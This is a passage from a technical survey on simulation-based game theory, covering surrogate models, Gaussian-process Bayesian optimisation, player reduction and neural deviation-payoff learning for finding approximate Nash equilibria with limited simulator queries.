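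These lower bounds also apply to surrogates, which learn about the game from the same queries. But the bounds are for arbitrary games, and restrictions on the payoffs can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of a few neighbours. Fearnley and colleagues' algorithm starts with everybody playing the same strategy and queries every profile in which only a few players depart from it. If each player has at most three neighbours, it needs to consider at most four departures at once. With 20 players and two strategies each, it queries 6,196 of the 1,048,576 profiles, which is enough to determine who affects whom and every payoff in the game.

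Congestion games can require even fewer queries. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, one with a fixed travel time and the other with a travel time that jumps at some unknown number of cars. Because travel time never falls as traffic increases, the analyst can find the jump by binary search, which takes about ten queries for 1,000 drivers.

In both examples the analyst knows what kind of structure to look for and gets a guarantee in return. Search heuristics can also benefit from structure that nobody has identified, as the tabu search did in the congestion games. A surrogate can do this more flexibly. It can learn that similar strategies earn similar payoffs, or that only the number of opponents using each strategy matters, and apply this to cells far from any the analyst has simulated. However, nothing guarantees that the pattern holds there. If the payoffs were independent random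 numbers, as in Jordan and colleagues' first test, training a surrogate on 440 cells would not help it predict the last one.

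## Learned payoff functions for games with continuous strategies

When a strategy is a number, such as a price or the fraction of its value that a bidder offers, a small change in strategy usually changes the payoff only a little, and a surrogate can learn from this regularity. But there are infinitely many strategy profiles, so an analyst cannot tabulate all the payoffs. Restricting the players to a grid of strategies makes the game finite, but the equilibrium may lie between the grid points. In *Learning payoff functions in infinite games*, Vorobeychik, Wellman and Singh (2007) instead fitted a function to the simulated payoffs and solved the game that the function defines. They knew of no earlier study of regression for this purpose.

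### An auction with a known answer

One of the two test games is an auction that theorists had already solved. Two bidders compete for one good. Each knows only their own value for it, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their bid. A strategy is a fraction $k$, and a bidder with value $x$ bids $kx$.

Suppose bidder 1 uses $k_1$ and bidder 2 uses a fraction $k_2$ that is at least as large. Bidder 1 wins if bidder 2's value is below $k_1x/k_2$, which has probability $k_1x/k_2$, and winning earns $(1-k_1)x$. Averaging over $x$ gives

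$$u(k_1,k_2)=\int_0^1 \frac{k_1x}{k_2}\,(1-k_1)x\,dx=\frac{k_1(1-k_1)}{3k_2}.$$

Since $k_2$ only scales this payoff, bidder 1's best fraction in this range is 1/2, which maximises $k_1(1-k_1)$. If $k_1$ is above $k_2$, the payoff is $(1-k_1)\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{k_2^2}{6k_1^2}\right)$. When $k_2$ is 1/2, this payoff falls as $k_1$ rises. So 1/2 is the best reply to 1/2, and in equilibrium both bidders bid half their value.

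A surrogate fitted to only three points can come close to this answer. Against a rival at 1/2, the fractions 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 earn 0.1400, 0.1537 and 0.0449, so an analyst who had simulated only these three would choose 0.6. Linear interpolation between the points would give the same choice, but the parabola through them peaks at 0.48, where the true payoff is 0.1665, almost the maximum of 0.1667.

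### Payoff error, strategy error and regret

Payoffs in this auction change little near the best bid. Against a rival at 1/2, bidding 0.4 earns 0.1600 and bidding 0.5 earns 0.1667. A surrogate whose errors stay below 0.007 can therefore predict that 0.4 is the best bid, which is a fifth too low. A bidder who uses 0.4 against this rival loses about 4% of the best payoff. If both bidders use 0.4, each could gain only about 0.003 by switching (to roughly 0.44), so the profile is a 0.003-equilibrium. Yet each bidder earns 0.20 there, compared with 0.167 when both use 1/2, so estimates of the bidders' profits or the seller's revenue based on this profile would be substantially wrong.

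Large payoff errors can also be harmless. A surrogate that overstates every payoff by 0.05 is far less accurate than the one above, but it gives the exact equilibrium because the payoff differences between strategies are correct.

In other games, a small error in strategy can greatly reduce the payoff. Suppose two bidders know that a good is worth 1 to each of them, and one bids 0.50. The other earns 0.49 by bidding 0.51 but nothing by bidding 0.49.

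Payoff error (how far the predictions are from the true payoffs), strategy error (how far the predicted equilibrium is from the true one) and regret are therefore different measures. The only general link among them here is the previous section's bound, that regret is at most twice the largest payoff error. Vorobeychik and colleagues judged their surrogates by the regret of the learned game's equilibrium in the true game.

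### What the 2007 regressions found

The surrogates predict a player's payoff from that player's own strategy and one of three summaries of the other players' strategies: their sum, their sum together with their sum of squares, or the full sorted list. None of these summaries includes which player chose which strategy, so the learned game is symmetric, like the true one.

The simplest surrogates were polynomials. In a quadratic with an interaction term, the payoff from strategy $s$, when the others' strategies add up to $\phi$, is

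$$\hat u(s,\phi)=a_2s^2+a_1s+c\,s\phi+\text{terms without } s.$$

If $a_2$ is negative, the best $s$ is where the slope $2a_2s+a_1+c\phi$ is zero. In a symmetric equilibrium of $m$ players, $\phi$ is $(m-1)s$, and so

$$s=-\frac{a_1}{2a_2+(m-1)c}.$$

An analyst can get the equilibrium directly from the fitted coefficients. A separable quadratic has $c=0$, so the predicted best strategy does not depend on what the other agents do.

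Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried local regression, which weights nearby data points more heavily, and support vector machines, a more flexible kind of regression. Because neither method gives a formula for the equilibrium, the researchers computed predicted payoffs on a grid and ran replicator dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly increases the probability of strategies that earn more than average.

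For the auction, they drew between 5 and 20 fractions at random, used the exact payoffs for every pair, and repeated this 200 times for each number of fractions. The baseline was the equilibrium among the sampled fractions. With fewer than 20 fractions, both quadratics had lower regret than the baseline, and third- and fourth-degree polynomials did worse than the quadratics because they overfitted. The separable quadratic's success is less surprising given that the true best reply to any fraction of 1/2 or more is exactly 1/2, so for half the range of rival fractions the best strategy doesn't depend on the rival's.

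They then added noise to the payoffs of five random fractions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, six times the equilibrium payoff, every method did very badly. As the noise fell, the quadratics improved much more than the baseline, and the one with the interaction term was usually best.

The second game has no known solution. Five agents bid in simultaneous auctions for time slots that they need to finish a job. Each agent's strategy is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a slot's price it counts as a cost while it's winning that slot. Vorobeychik and colleagues simulated all 53,130 profiles of 21 evenly spaced values and treated the average payoffs as the true game.

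In one test they trained on five of these values, from 0.80 to 1.00. Both quadratics gave an equilibrium at 0.876. Since that value wasn't on the grid, they measured its regret by running new simulations with everyone at 0.876 and with one agent deviating to each of the 21 values. The regret was 0.0027. Solving the simulated table directly gave a mixture of 0.85 (94%) and 0.90 (6%), with a regret of 0.0238. That is about nine times as high, even though the mixture's average strategy, 0.853, is close to 0.876.

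In a larger test, with 100 random training sets of five to ten strategies, the quadratics again had lower regret than the best simulated profile, especially when data were scarce. The choice of opponent summary made little difference to the quadratics, but the support vector machine did better with the two sums than with the full list. The support vector machine also had the lowest regret of the mixed-strategy methods when the training data were noisy. Adding training strategies sometimes increased regret with local regression.

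Regret measures the quality of the final solution, and Vorobeychik and colleagues also tried using it earlier, in two experiments on the auction. In the first, they selected among four fitted polynomials by either the lowest estimated regret or the lowest mean squared payoff error on held-out data. Selecting by payoff error consistently gave better choices. In the second, they trained a model to predict each profile's regret directly and took the profile with the lowest prediction. This beat learning the payoffs when the data were noiseless, did about as well with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and was generally worse at 0.25 and 1. One likely reason is that regret is a maximum over deviations, and the largest of several noisy gains is usually an overestimate.

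### A surrogate that knows where it is uncertain

The 2007 experiments used fixed datasets, and the choice of new queries was left to future work. Choosing them well requires knowing where the surrogate is unreliable. A Gaussian process, a type of regression model, estimates this by giving each prediction an uncertainty. It treats the payoff function as random and assumes that nearby profiles have correlated payoffs. A kernel function sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance $d$. A common choice is $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is the length scale.

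Suppose that before any simulation every payoff has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that the length scale is 0.2, and that one noiseless run returns a payoff of 1. At a distance of 0.1 the correlation is 0.88, so the model predicts 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At a distance of 0.4 it predicts 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99, so the run has told us almost nothing there. With many runs, the prediction and its variance at a profile $x$ are

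$$\mu(x)=\kappa^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=\kappa(x,x)-\kappa^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\kappa,$$

where $y$ lists the simulated payoffs, $K$ holds the kernel values between simulated profiles, $\kappa$ on its own holds those between $x$ and the simulated profiles, $\kappa(x,x)$ is the variance before any data, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise. Inverting the matrix gets expensive, and without approximations the model is limited to a few thousand simulated profiles. Researchers also use Gaussian processes for games with many symmetric players and for tables of matches between trained agents.

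Bayesian optimisation uses these uncertainties to choose which profile to simulate next. It fits the model to a few initial runs, picks a profile using an acquisition rule, simulates it, refits the model and repeats. The rule is ordinarily designed to find the highest payoff, but in a game the goal is an equilibrium, so the rule must also take deviations into account.

Picheny, Binois and Habbal (2016), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to find Nash equilibria*, proposed two acquisition rules for finding pure equilibria on a grid, with a separate Gaussian process for each player's payoff. One rule simulates the profile most likely to be an equilibrium. It uses the Gaussian processes to compute the probability that each player's strategy beats all of their alternatives against the others' strategies, then multiplies these probabilities together.

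The other rule, stepwise uncertainty reduction, draws 20 complete games that fit the data, solves each, and measures how widely the players' equilibrium payoffs vary. For each candidate query, it then updates the drawn games under each of 20 possible results and solves them again. It selects the query expected to reduce the variation most. Evaluating one candidate takes 400 equilibrium computations, so the rule is worth using only if the simulator is slow.

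Picheny and colleagues compared both with a fixed-point method, in which players repeatedly move part of the way towards their best responses. The table gives the number of simulator evaluations over five runs of each.

| Test game | Profiles on the grid | Most probable equilibrium | Uncertainty reduction | Fixed-point method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 1 variable each | 961 | 9–10 | 8–14 | 200–1,000 |
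| 4 players, 2 variables each | 83,521 | 83–95 | 81–88 | 3,000–5,000 |
| 4 players, 4 variables each | 83,521 | 196–221 | 208–232 | 5,000–7,000 |

In the two-player game, two of the five fixed-point runs also ended at a point that isn't an equilibrium. The savings are large, but the four-player games are easy for a surrogate because each player's cost is a quadratic function of the strategies. Most of the evaluations in those games were also initial ones not chosen by an acquisition rule (80 in the smaller game and 160 in the larger). The grid gave each player only 17 strategies, while the fixed-point method searched the continuous space.

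### Acquisition rules with guarantees

Neither rule comes with a proof that it finds an equilibrium. The rule in Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and O'Reilly's *Approximating Nash Equilibria for Black-Box Games* (2018), which simulates the profile with the lowest estimated regret, also lacks one. Instead of searching for each player's best response, it estimates that response's payoff as the average predicted payoff over the player's strategies plus a multiple of the predictions' spread.

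Tay, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *No-regret Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimization for Finding Nash Equilibria with Unknown Utilities*, built a rule around confidence bounds, which are the predicted payoff plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

1. From the bounds on payoffs, compute bounds on the regret of every profile.
2. Report the profile whose regret could be lowest.
3. Find the player who might gain most by deviating from it, and that player's most promising deviation.
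4. Simulate either the reported profile or the deviation, whichever has the more uncertain payoff, then update the model and go back to step 1.

This is like a confirmation run done one profile at a time, starting with the deviation most likely to refute the candidate. Tay and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the average regret of the reported profiles approaches the lowest regret of any pure profile. Papers in this field call this a "no-regret" guarantee. With the kernel above, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ queries, so halving it takes about four times as many queries.

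The proof assumes that the payoff function belongs to the family of functions that the kernel can generate, and that the analyst knows an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. An analyst with a new simulator usually knows neither. If the assumed limit is too low, the confidence bounds are too narrow and the search can miss a profitable deviation. The auction in which both bidders know that the good is worth 1 violates the first assumption, because the payoff jumps when one bid passes the other.

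In the experiments, Tay and colleagues' rule ended with the lowest regret in two of three games. One was a set of random games in which every pure profile had a regret of at least 0.05. Picheny and colleagues' most-probable-equilibrium rule did poorly there, because the probability it maximises is zero everywhere, but did well in the other two games, which have pure equilibria.

Tay and colleagues also extended the method to mixed equilibria of discretised games, with 10 or 16 strategies per player. The extended version draws a game from within the confidence bounds and solves it. It then simulates the most uncertain pure profile among those that could be played under the solution or under a deviation that looks profitable. They note that both versions are hard to scale to strategies with many dimensions.

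*No-Regret Learning of Nash Equilibrium for Black-Box Games via Gaussian Processes* (Han, Zhang and Chen, 2024) presents a later algorithm that adds up all players' gains from deviating from each strategy profile. It discards every profile whose total can't be zero according to the bounds, then simulates the most uncertain of the rest. In four games, it matched or beat the rules of Al-Dujaili and colleagues and of Picheny and colleagues. Its guarantee assumes that the payoffs are random draws from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and that an exact equilibrium exists among the profiles considered. However, Han and colleagues re-estimate the kernel's settings from the data at every step.

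### How fine a grid, and when to stop

*Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games* (Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti, 2019) gives rules for choosing queries and deciding when to stop in two-player zero-sum games. The goal is to find the first player's maximin strategy, which earns the most if the opponent sees it and replies as harmfully as possible. This matches an equilibrium only under extra conditions. In matching pennies, for example, both pure strategies have a worst case of −1, while the equilibrium mixture earns 0 on average.

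The main algorithm repeatedly simulates the leading candidate and its strongest challenger, each against the reply that looks worst for it. It stops when the candidate's lower confidence bound is above the challenger's upper bound, to within a chosen tolerance. The number of queries grows as the noise increases and as the strategies get closer in value, but it grows only logarithmically with the number of profiles.

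For continuous strategies they work on a grid, and this is where smoothness comes in. They assume that the chance of the payoff's slope exceeding $L$ anywhere is at most $ae^{-L^2/b^2}$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the kernel. To keep the loss from using a grid within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta/2$, each player needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{b}{2\epsilon}\sqrt{\ln\frac{4a}{\delta}}\,\right\rceil+1$$

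evenly spaced strategies on the interval from 0 to 1. With $a=1$, $b=2$, $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, that is 40 each, or 1,600 profiles. The slope is then at most 3.84 with 95% probability, and no strategy is further than 1/78 from a grid point, so moving to the grid changes the payoff by at most 0.049.

Marchesi and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games, with a target confidence of 90%. In very smooth games, an older method that assumes nothing about how payoffs are related stopped within the limit of 100,000 queries in 47% of runs, after about 42,000 queries on average. The new algorithm stopped in 77%, after about 5,700 queries, and identified the right profile in 93%. A version that ignored correlations between profiles needed only about 3,500 queries but was right in just 79%. So accounting for the correlations improved accuracy, while most of the reduction in queries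 came from the other assumptions about the payoffs.

In a set of much rougher games, the algorithm stopped early every time but identified the exact profile in only 67% of runs. Some of its other answers may have been within the tolerance. Another of their algorithms, which uses the whole budget and eliminates profiles one by one, was right every time in those games.

The experiments also included a game in which a ground unit picks the launch angle of a missile and an aircraft picks where to release a flare. Its payoffs don't come from a Gaussian process, so the theory doesn't apply. The loss from using a grid was still below the theoretical limit in most cases.

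### Cheaper simulators and weaker information

*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (Zhang, Simeone and Poor, 2025) extends Tay and colleagues' rule to analysts who have both a slow, accurate simulator and faster, rougher ones. The motivating example is a telecoms network where one application saves power by switching off transmitters that another would use. The method models a rough simulator's payoff as correlated with the accurate one's. If the correlation is 0.9, even a noise-free rough result leaves 19% of the variance in the true payoff unexplained, and repeating it doesn't help. The algorithm explores by choosing the queries that yield the most information for the simulation budget they use. After each round of exploration, it runs the accurate simulator once, either on a candidate equilibrium or on the deviation from it that looks most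 profitable. The no-regret guarantee still holds as the budget grows, under a similar smoothness assumption. In the paper's experiments, this approach found better approximate equilibria than methods that used only the accurate simulator with the same budget.

Other work uses what the analyst knows about the game. In a potential game, such as a congestion game, one function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy, so its maximum is an equilibrium. Aprem and Roberts (2018), in *A Bayesian optimization approach to compute the Nash equilibria of potential games*, use this structure without computing the function explicitly. *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (2025) returns to learning regret directly. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator recommends a strategy to each player, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.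 The method fits a Gaussian process to the regret of such recommendations and simulates where the expected improvement on the best result so far is largest.

Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, find equilibria without payoff data by asking each player which of two options is better, given what the others do. They fit a quadratic function for each player so that it ranks the options correctly, solve the resulting game, and ask the next questions about that solution and the players' predicted best replies. Early questions range widely, and later ones concentrate near the predicted equilibrium, where the rankings have to be right. The fitted functions may be far from the true payoffs, but the method still works because a pure equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks their own options. However, rankings alone can't show how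 large a player's regret is.

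## Games with a hundred players: learning deviation payoffs

The surrogates in the previous section work because strategies are numbers, and strategies with similar numbers earn similar payoffs. Five trading programs written by different people have no such ordering. But when many players are interchangeable, a player's payoff often changes little if one other player switches strategy. In a market with 100 traders, for example, one trader's profit should hardly depend on whether 36 or 37 of the others run a particular program.

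An analyst needs some regularity of this sort because the table is so large. A symmetric game with 100 players and five strategies has

$$\binom{104}{4} = 4{,}598{,}126$$

different profiles, and the researchers who compared surrogates at this size allowed at most 5,000 queries, or one for every 920 profiles. Even confirming a candidate can cost more than that. If everybody plays the same strategy, a confirmation run covers five profiles. For a mixture of two strategies it covers 401, and for a mixture of three it covers 15,251.

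Computation used to be an obstacle too, because a solver needs deviation payoffs at thousands of mixtures, and each strategy's deviation payoff at each mixture is a weighted average over 4,421,275 combinations of the other players' choices. In *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs*, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman (2023) rearranged the stored payoffs so that equilibrium search runs roughly 10,000 times faster. A complete table for 100 players and six strategies now fits in memory, so the remaining difficulty is filling it by simulation.

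### Replacing many players with a few

Before surrogate models, analysts handled large symmetric games by player reduction. They ran selected simulations of the full game, used the results as payoffs in a game with far fewer players, and treated the smaller game's equilibria as approximate equilibria of the full game.

In hierarchical reduction, each player of the small game controls an equal share of the agents. When five players represent 25 agents, a profile with two players on strategy A, one on B and two on C stands for 10, 5 and 10 agents. But a deviation in the small game moves five agents at once, while equilibrium in the full game depends on whether one agent can gain by deviating alone.

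A reduced game in which each player controls several people can have false equilibria. For example, each of 100 people can pay 1 towards a shared project, and each contribution is worth 0.06 to everybody. Nobody should contribute, since paying 1 returns only 0.06 to the payer. But in a five-player reduction each player controls 20 people, whose joint contributions return 1.2 to each of them. Everybody contributing is therefore an equilibrium of the small game, although its regret in the full game is 0.94. In *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012) describe the same fault in a game where agents build links to each other, and note that the reduction can also miss real equilibria.

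Twins reduction has only two players. Each treats itself as one agent and its opponent as all the others, so the reduction gets the shared project right. However, a two-player profile contains at most two strategies, so the reduction carries no information about how three or more interact. In a simulated credit network that Wiedenbeck and Wellman studied, no strategy was dominated (always worse than some other strategy), but twins reduction made many of them look dominated.

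Their own method, deviation-preserving reduction, keeps the single-agent view and allows more players. Each player of the small game sees itself as one agent and each of the others as a block of agents. With 25 agents and five players, a block is 24 / 4 = 6 agents. The payoffs for the profile above, with two players on A, one on B and two on C, then come from three different simulations:

| Payoff needed | What the other four players do | Agents on A, B and C in the simulation |
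|---|---|---|
| Playing A | A, B, C, C | 7, 6, 12 |
| Playing B | A, A, C, C | 12, 1, 12 |
| Playing C | A, A, B, C | 12, 6, 7 |

A profile in which every player uses the same strategy is an equilibrium of this small game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. With $p$ players and $m$ strategies, the reduction requires simulating $m\binom{p+m-2}{p-1}$ profiles. For the game with 100 players and five strategies, a ten-player version with blocks of 11 needs 3,575 profiles, which fits within 5,000 queries, while a twelve-player version needs 6,825.

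Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the reductions on 250 instances of each type of game, mostly with 12 agents and six strategies so that they could compute regret in the full game. Deviation-preserving reduction had lower regret than hierarchical reduction even when it used fewer profiles. According to Wellman and colleagues, Erik Brinkman later used deviation-preserving reductions to four and six players to study financial markets with up to 216 agents, and checked that the regret from the reduction was small compared with the random variation in the model.

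The error from reduction can still be arbitrarily large. Mixtures are a particular problem because the share of players choosing a strategy varies more when there are fewer players. For example, if a strategy's payoff is minus the square of the share of other players who choose it, and everybody chooses it with probability 0.5, the expected payoff against 99 independent opponents is −0.2525. Against the nine opponents in the ten-player reduction, it is −0.2778, an error of 10% even if every simulated payoff is exact. The reduction also wastes data, since it prescribes which profiles to simulate and uses only one strategy's payoff from each.

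### Regression on counts

A regression can use all the payoffs from any profile. The first attempt for large games combined linear regression on the strategy counts with twins reduction, and in Wiedenbeck and Wellman's tests its regret was about ten times that of the other methods. Payoffs in those games weren't linear, so they turned to Gaussian processes, the regression models that the previous section used for continuous strategies. Their early version, in *Learning Payoffs in Large Symmetric Games* (2015), did much worse than deviation-preserving reduction when both had only 360 runs of a 61-player game, but it had lower regret with more data.

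Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman (2018) developed the method further in *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players*. They describe a profile by how many players chose each strategy, for instance (40, 25, 20, 10, 5), and train a separate Gaussian process for each strategy on the profiles in which at least one player chose it. The strategies need not resemble one another, because each model generalises only over the counts.

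The learned model predicts a payoff for any pure profile, but the solver still needs deviation payoffs, and summing 4.4 million predictions for each is too slow. Several shortcuts avoid the full sum. One averages the predictions for randomly drawn profiles, but the randomness interferes with the solver. Another makes a single prediction using the average number of players choosing each strategy, which is fast and smooth but ignores the variation around that average. A third takes a weighted average over profiles close to the most likely one, but its estimates jump when the most likely profile changes.

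The best shortcut replaces the sum with an integral. With two strategies, the number of opponents who choose the first is approximately normally distributed, with mean $\mu = 99q$ and variance $s^2 = 99q(1-q)$, where $q$ is its probability. A Gaussian process prediction is a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each simulated profile. If $x_i$ is the number of opponents on the first strategy in simulated profile $i$, the average of its kernel term over the normal distribution is

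$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(c-x_i)^2/2\ell^2}\right] = \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{\ell^2+s^2}}\;e^{-(\mu-x_i)^2/2(\ell^2+s^2)},$$

where $c$ is the random count and $\ell$ the length scale. The result is another kernel term, only lower and wider. With $q = 0.5$ and a length scale of 10, the width grows from 10 to 11.2. With more strategies, matrices take the place of $\ell^2$ and $s^2$, and the solver gets a smooth estimate without any sampling.

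The choice of training profiles mattered as much as the formula. When Wiedenbeck and colleagues spread the profiles over the whole range of player counts for each strategy, average payoff errors were low but the computed equilibria were poor. Most equilibria use only a few strategies, so the profiles that matter have no players, or a single deviating player, on the other strategies. Such profiles are rare in a random sample, and the regression was least accurate on them. The researchers fixed this by including many of them in the training data.

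They then compared the method with deviation-preserving reduction on 120 generated games with 33, 65 or 129 players. Both methods used the same data, which was chosen to suit the reduction. The integral version had the lowest error in deviation payoffs at every size and in most types of game. In another test, with noisy payoffs, its equilibria also had lower regret than those of the reduction, whether the reduction used one run per profile or as many as 100.

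But the integral works only for fully symmetric games and this particular kernel, and each evaluation has to use every training profile. When Sam Sokota, Caleb Ho and Bryce Wiedenbeck compared it with a newer method, they couldn't run it on games with more than five strategies or on larger datasets.

### Learning what the solver needs

Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, train a surrogate that takes a mixture followed by all players and predicts the deviation payoff of every strategy against it, without estimating pure-profile payoffs.

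Replicator dynamics, the solver from the previous section, shows why this is enough. At each step it updates the probability of every strategy $s$ in the current mixture $\sigma_t$:

$$\sigma_{t+1}(s)=\sigma_t(s)\left[1+\alpha\left(u(s,\sigma_t)-\bar u(\sigma_t)\right)\right],$$

where $u(s,\sigma_t)$ is the deviation payoff, $\bar u(\sigma_t)$ is the average payoff under the mixture and $\alpha$ is a step size. If two strategies each have probability 0.5 and earn 60 and 50, the average is 55, and a step size of 0.01 moves the first to 0.525. The payoffs of individual pure profiles never appear. Other solvers need the strategy with the highest deviation payoff, or the derivatives of deviation payoffs, and a neural network can supply both.

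The simulator, however, only accepts pure profiles, so the analyst cannot query a deviation payoff directly. The analyst picks a mixture, draws a strategy from it for each player, runs the simulator once on the resulting profile, and uses the payoffs as training labels for the mixture. Suppose 100 drivers each take road A with probability 0.4, and a driver on A earns 100 minus the number of other drivers there. The deviation payoff of A is 100 − 39.6 = 60.4. If 45 drivers draw A, each shares the road with 44 others and earns 56, so the label is 4.4 too low. Errors of about 5 are typical in this example.

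These errors average out. From one driver's point of view, the other 99 are independent draws from the mixture, which is exactly the situation that the deviation payoff describes. A network that minimises squared error learns the average label, and since it also uses labels from similar mixtures, it doesn't need many samples at any one of them. (As Sokota and colleagues write their training loss, each strategy counts once per profile however many players chose it. This shifts the average slightly for rarely played strategies, but by less than one player.)

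The network has three shared layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, followed by a small separate output branch, or head, for each strategy. One query can train several heads at once, but only those of strategies that somebody played. This is a potential weakness for strategies outside the equilibrium, because profiles drawn from the equilibrium never contain them. Their heads have to learn from nearby mixtures that give these strategies a small probability. This works well with 100 players, because a strategy with a probability of 0.02 appears in 87% of sampled profiles. With five players, it appears in only 10%.

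Sokota and colleagues spend half the queries on a general picture of the game and half on the neighbourhoods of candidate equilibria. With 5,000 queries, the procedure is:

1. Draw 2,500 mixtures from across the whole range, sample one profile from each, simulate it and fit the network.
2. Solve for equilibria using the network's predictions.
3. Draw 250 mixtures close to these candidates (the typical distance is about 0.05), sample and simulate a profile from each, and add the results to the data.
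4. Refit the network on all the data and go back to step 2. After ten rounds, solve once more and return the result.

Candidates often lie on the edge of the range of valid mixtures, where some strategies have probability zero, so many of the random points in step 3 fall outside the range. Moving each of these points to the nearest valid mixture puts extra samples on the edges, which improved the results.

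The loop concentrates accuracy where it affects the answer, and it can correct some of its mistakes. If the network overestimates a strategy, the solver moves towards that strategy, and the next round simulates there. An underestimated strategy is harder to correct because it stays out of the candidate, and the new samples contain it only at small probabilities. In 2026, Lanier and colleagues tested this sampling rule on two-player games, using the same surrogate throughout. It tied with their own rule in one game and did worse in the other. Other researchers have extended the network to take a design parameter, such as an auction's reserve price, as an extra input.

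### How far the method scales

All the experiments use generated games in place of simulators, because measuring true regret requires known payoffs. Some are congestion games, and the others are additive and multiplicative sine games, in which payoffs depend on the sum or the product of a low-degree polynomial and a slowly varying sine function. Sokota and colleagues scaled the payoffs in every game to have a standard deviation of 1, so a regret of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

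With 100 players and five strategies, the network and the Gaussian process method both found good equilibria in congestion games, but the Gaussian process method's regret rose much more than the network's in the two kinds of sine game.

Sokota and colleagues then tested the network alone on additive sine games. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made hardly any difference. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the network's equilibria were still about as good as those the Gaussian process method found from the same number of noiseless queries. The noise was harder to handle than what many simulators would produce, because all the players on a strategy received the same noisy payoff and averaging over them didn't help.

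Regret fell as the number of players grew. Sokota and colleagues suggest that this may be because more players leave fewer strategies unplayed in each profile, which gives every head more data. If payoffs depend mainly on the share of players choosing each strategy, another reason may be that the labels are less noisy. When each player chooses a strategy with probability 0.5, the share choosing it typically varies by 5 percentage points between profiles with 100 players, but by only 0.5 points with 10,000.

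They tested how many strategies the method can handle by fixing the number of players at 10,000 and increasing the number of strategies. Regret stayed low even with many strategies, but the test was favourable because players greatly outnumbered strategies. Their preliminary experiments suggest that performance falls off much faster when the two numbers are similar, so an analyst with twelve agents and ten strategies shouldn't expect results like these.

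For games with several roles, such as buyers and sellers, the input is one mixture for each role. In games with 1,200 players and 12 strategies in total, performance mostly improved as the number of roles increased. Adding roles also reduces the number of profiles, from about 2 × 10²⁶ with one role to about 7 × 10¹³ with six roles of 200 players and two strategies each.

The method assumes that all players in a role follow the same mixture, so it can't find equilibria in which identical players behave differently. In the generated games, payoffs change gradually with the number of players using a strategy. A simulated market that collapses when the fortieth trader adopts some program would be a harder test, since both the network and the sampling rule depend on nearby mixtures having similar payoffs.

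### Confirmation runs with many players

Sokota and colleagues report that median regret was mostly low but occasional bad solutions raised the average. An analyst therefore has to check whether a particular solution is one of the bad ones.

Simulating every combination that a mixture can produce is out of the question, but sampling isn't. The analyst draws the other 99 players' strategies from the candidate, gives the remaining player a chosen strategy, runs the simulator and averages the results. By the same Hoeffding calculation as for the 21 by 21 game, estimating five deviation payoffs to within 5% of the payoff range with 95% confidence takes

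$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 5 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}060$$

runs for each strategy, or 5,300 in all. That determines the regret to within a tenth of the payoff range. The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so a game with 10,000 players would take no more runs. Still, this is more than the whole budget of 5,000 queries for finding the candidate.

Sokota and colleagues tried a check that took less computation, with 1,000 queries per candidate, on games with 100 players and five strategies. In congestion games the estimated regrets were accurate. In the sine games they were often too high, especially in the multiplicative ones.

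Noise alone can produce such overestimates, because the largest of several noisy gains tends to be too high. An exact equilibrium that mixes all five strategies has a true regret of zero. If each strategy's payoff varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, then the mean of 1,000 runs has a standard error of 0.032. The highest of five such means is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so the equilibrium would appear to have a regret of about 0.04.

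An analyst who trusts the estimate will reject some good solutions. That is safer than accepting bad ones, but Sokota and colleagues tested only candidates with low true regret, so their test can't show how often a bad candidate would pass. The bandit method of Jecmen and colleagues gives an interval for the regret, so the analyst can see when there are too few runs to decide.

### When nobody knows which players are alike

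The methods described so far depend on the analyst knowing that players are interchangeable. If 300 players each choose among three strategies and the analyst doesn't know which players are alike, there are about 10¹⁴³ profiles to distinguish. Li and Wellman (2020), in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, look for structure in the payoff data and use it to decide what kind of surrogate to fit.

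Their first algorithm, K-Roles, assumes that the players fall into a small number of roles, and the analyst chooses how many. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. Simulate new profiles near the current candidate.
2. Estimate every player's deviation payoffs by averaging what that player earned with each strategy in the new data.
3. Group players with similar deviation payoffs into roles, using a standard clustering method.
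4. Fit a payoff model for each role. The inputs are the number of players in each role who chose each strategy.
5. Solve the resulting game for an equilibrium in which all players in a role use the same mixture, and make this the new candidate.

The algorithm first separates the players into roles because the regression in step 4 pools the data of everyone in a role. With 100 new profiles and three strategies, one player's average payoff for each strategy is based on only about 33 noisy samples, whereas a role of 100 players provides a hundred times as many. If the grouping is wrong, the regression pools players with different incentives, and more data will not correct the fit unless the grouping changes. The algorithm therefore regroups the players in every round.

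Li and Wellman tested K-Roles on games with 300 players, three strategies and three hidden roles, adding 100 queries per iteration. Starting from a random assignment, K-Roles recovered the true roles within a few iterations. Its equilibria had lower regret than those of an older clustering method that allows only two groups and uses linear regression. However, they gave K-Roles the correct number of roles, which an analyst with a real simulator would have to guess.

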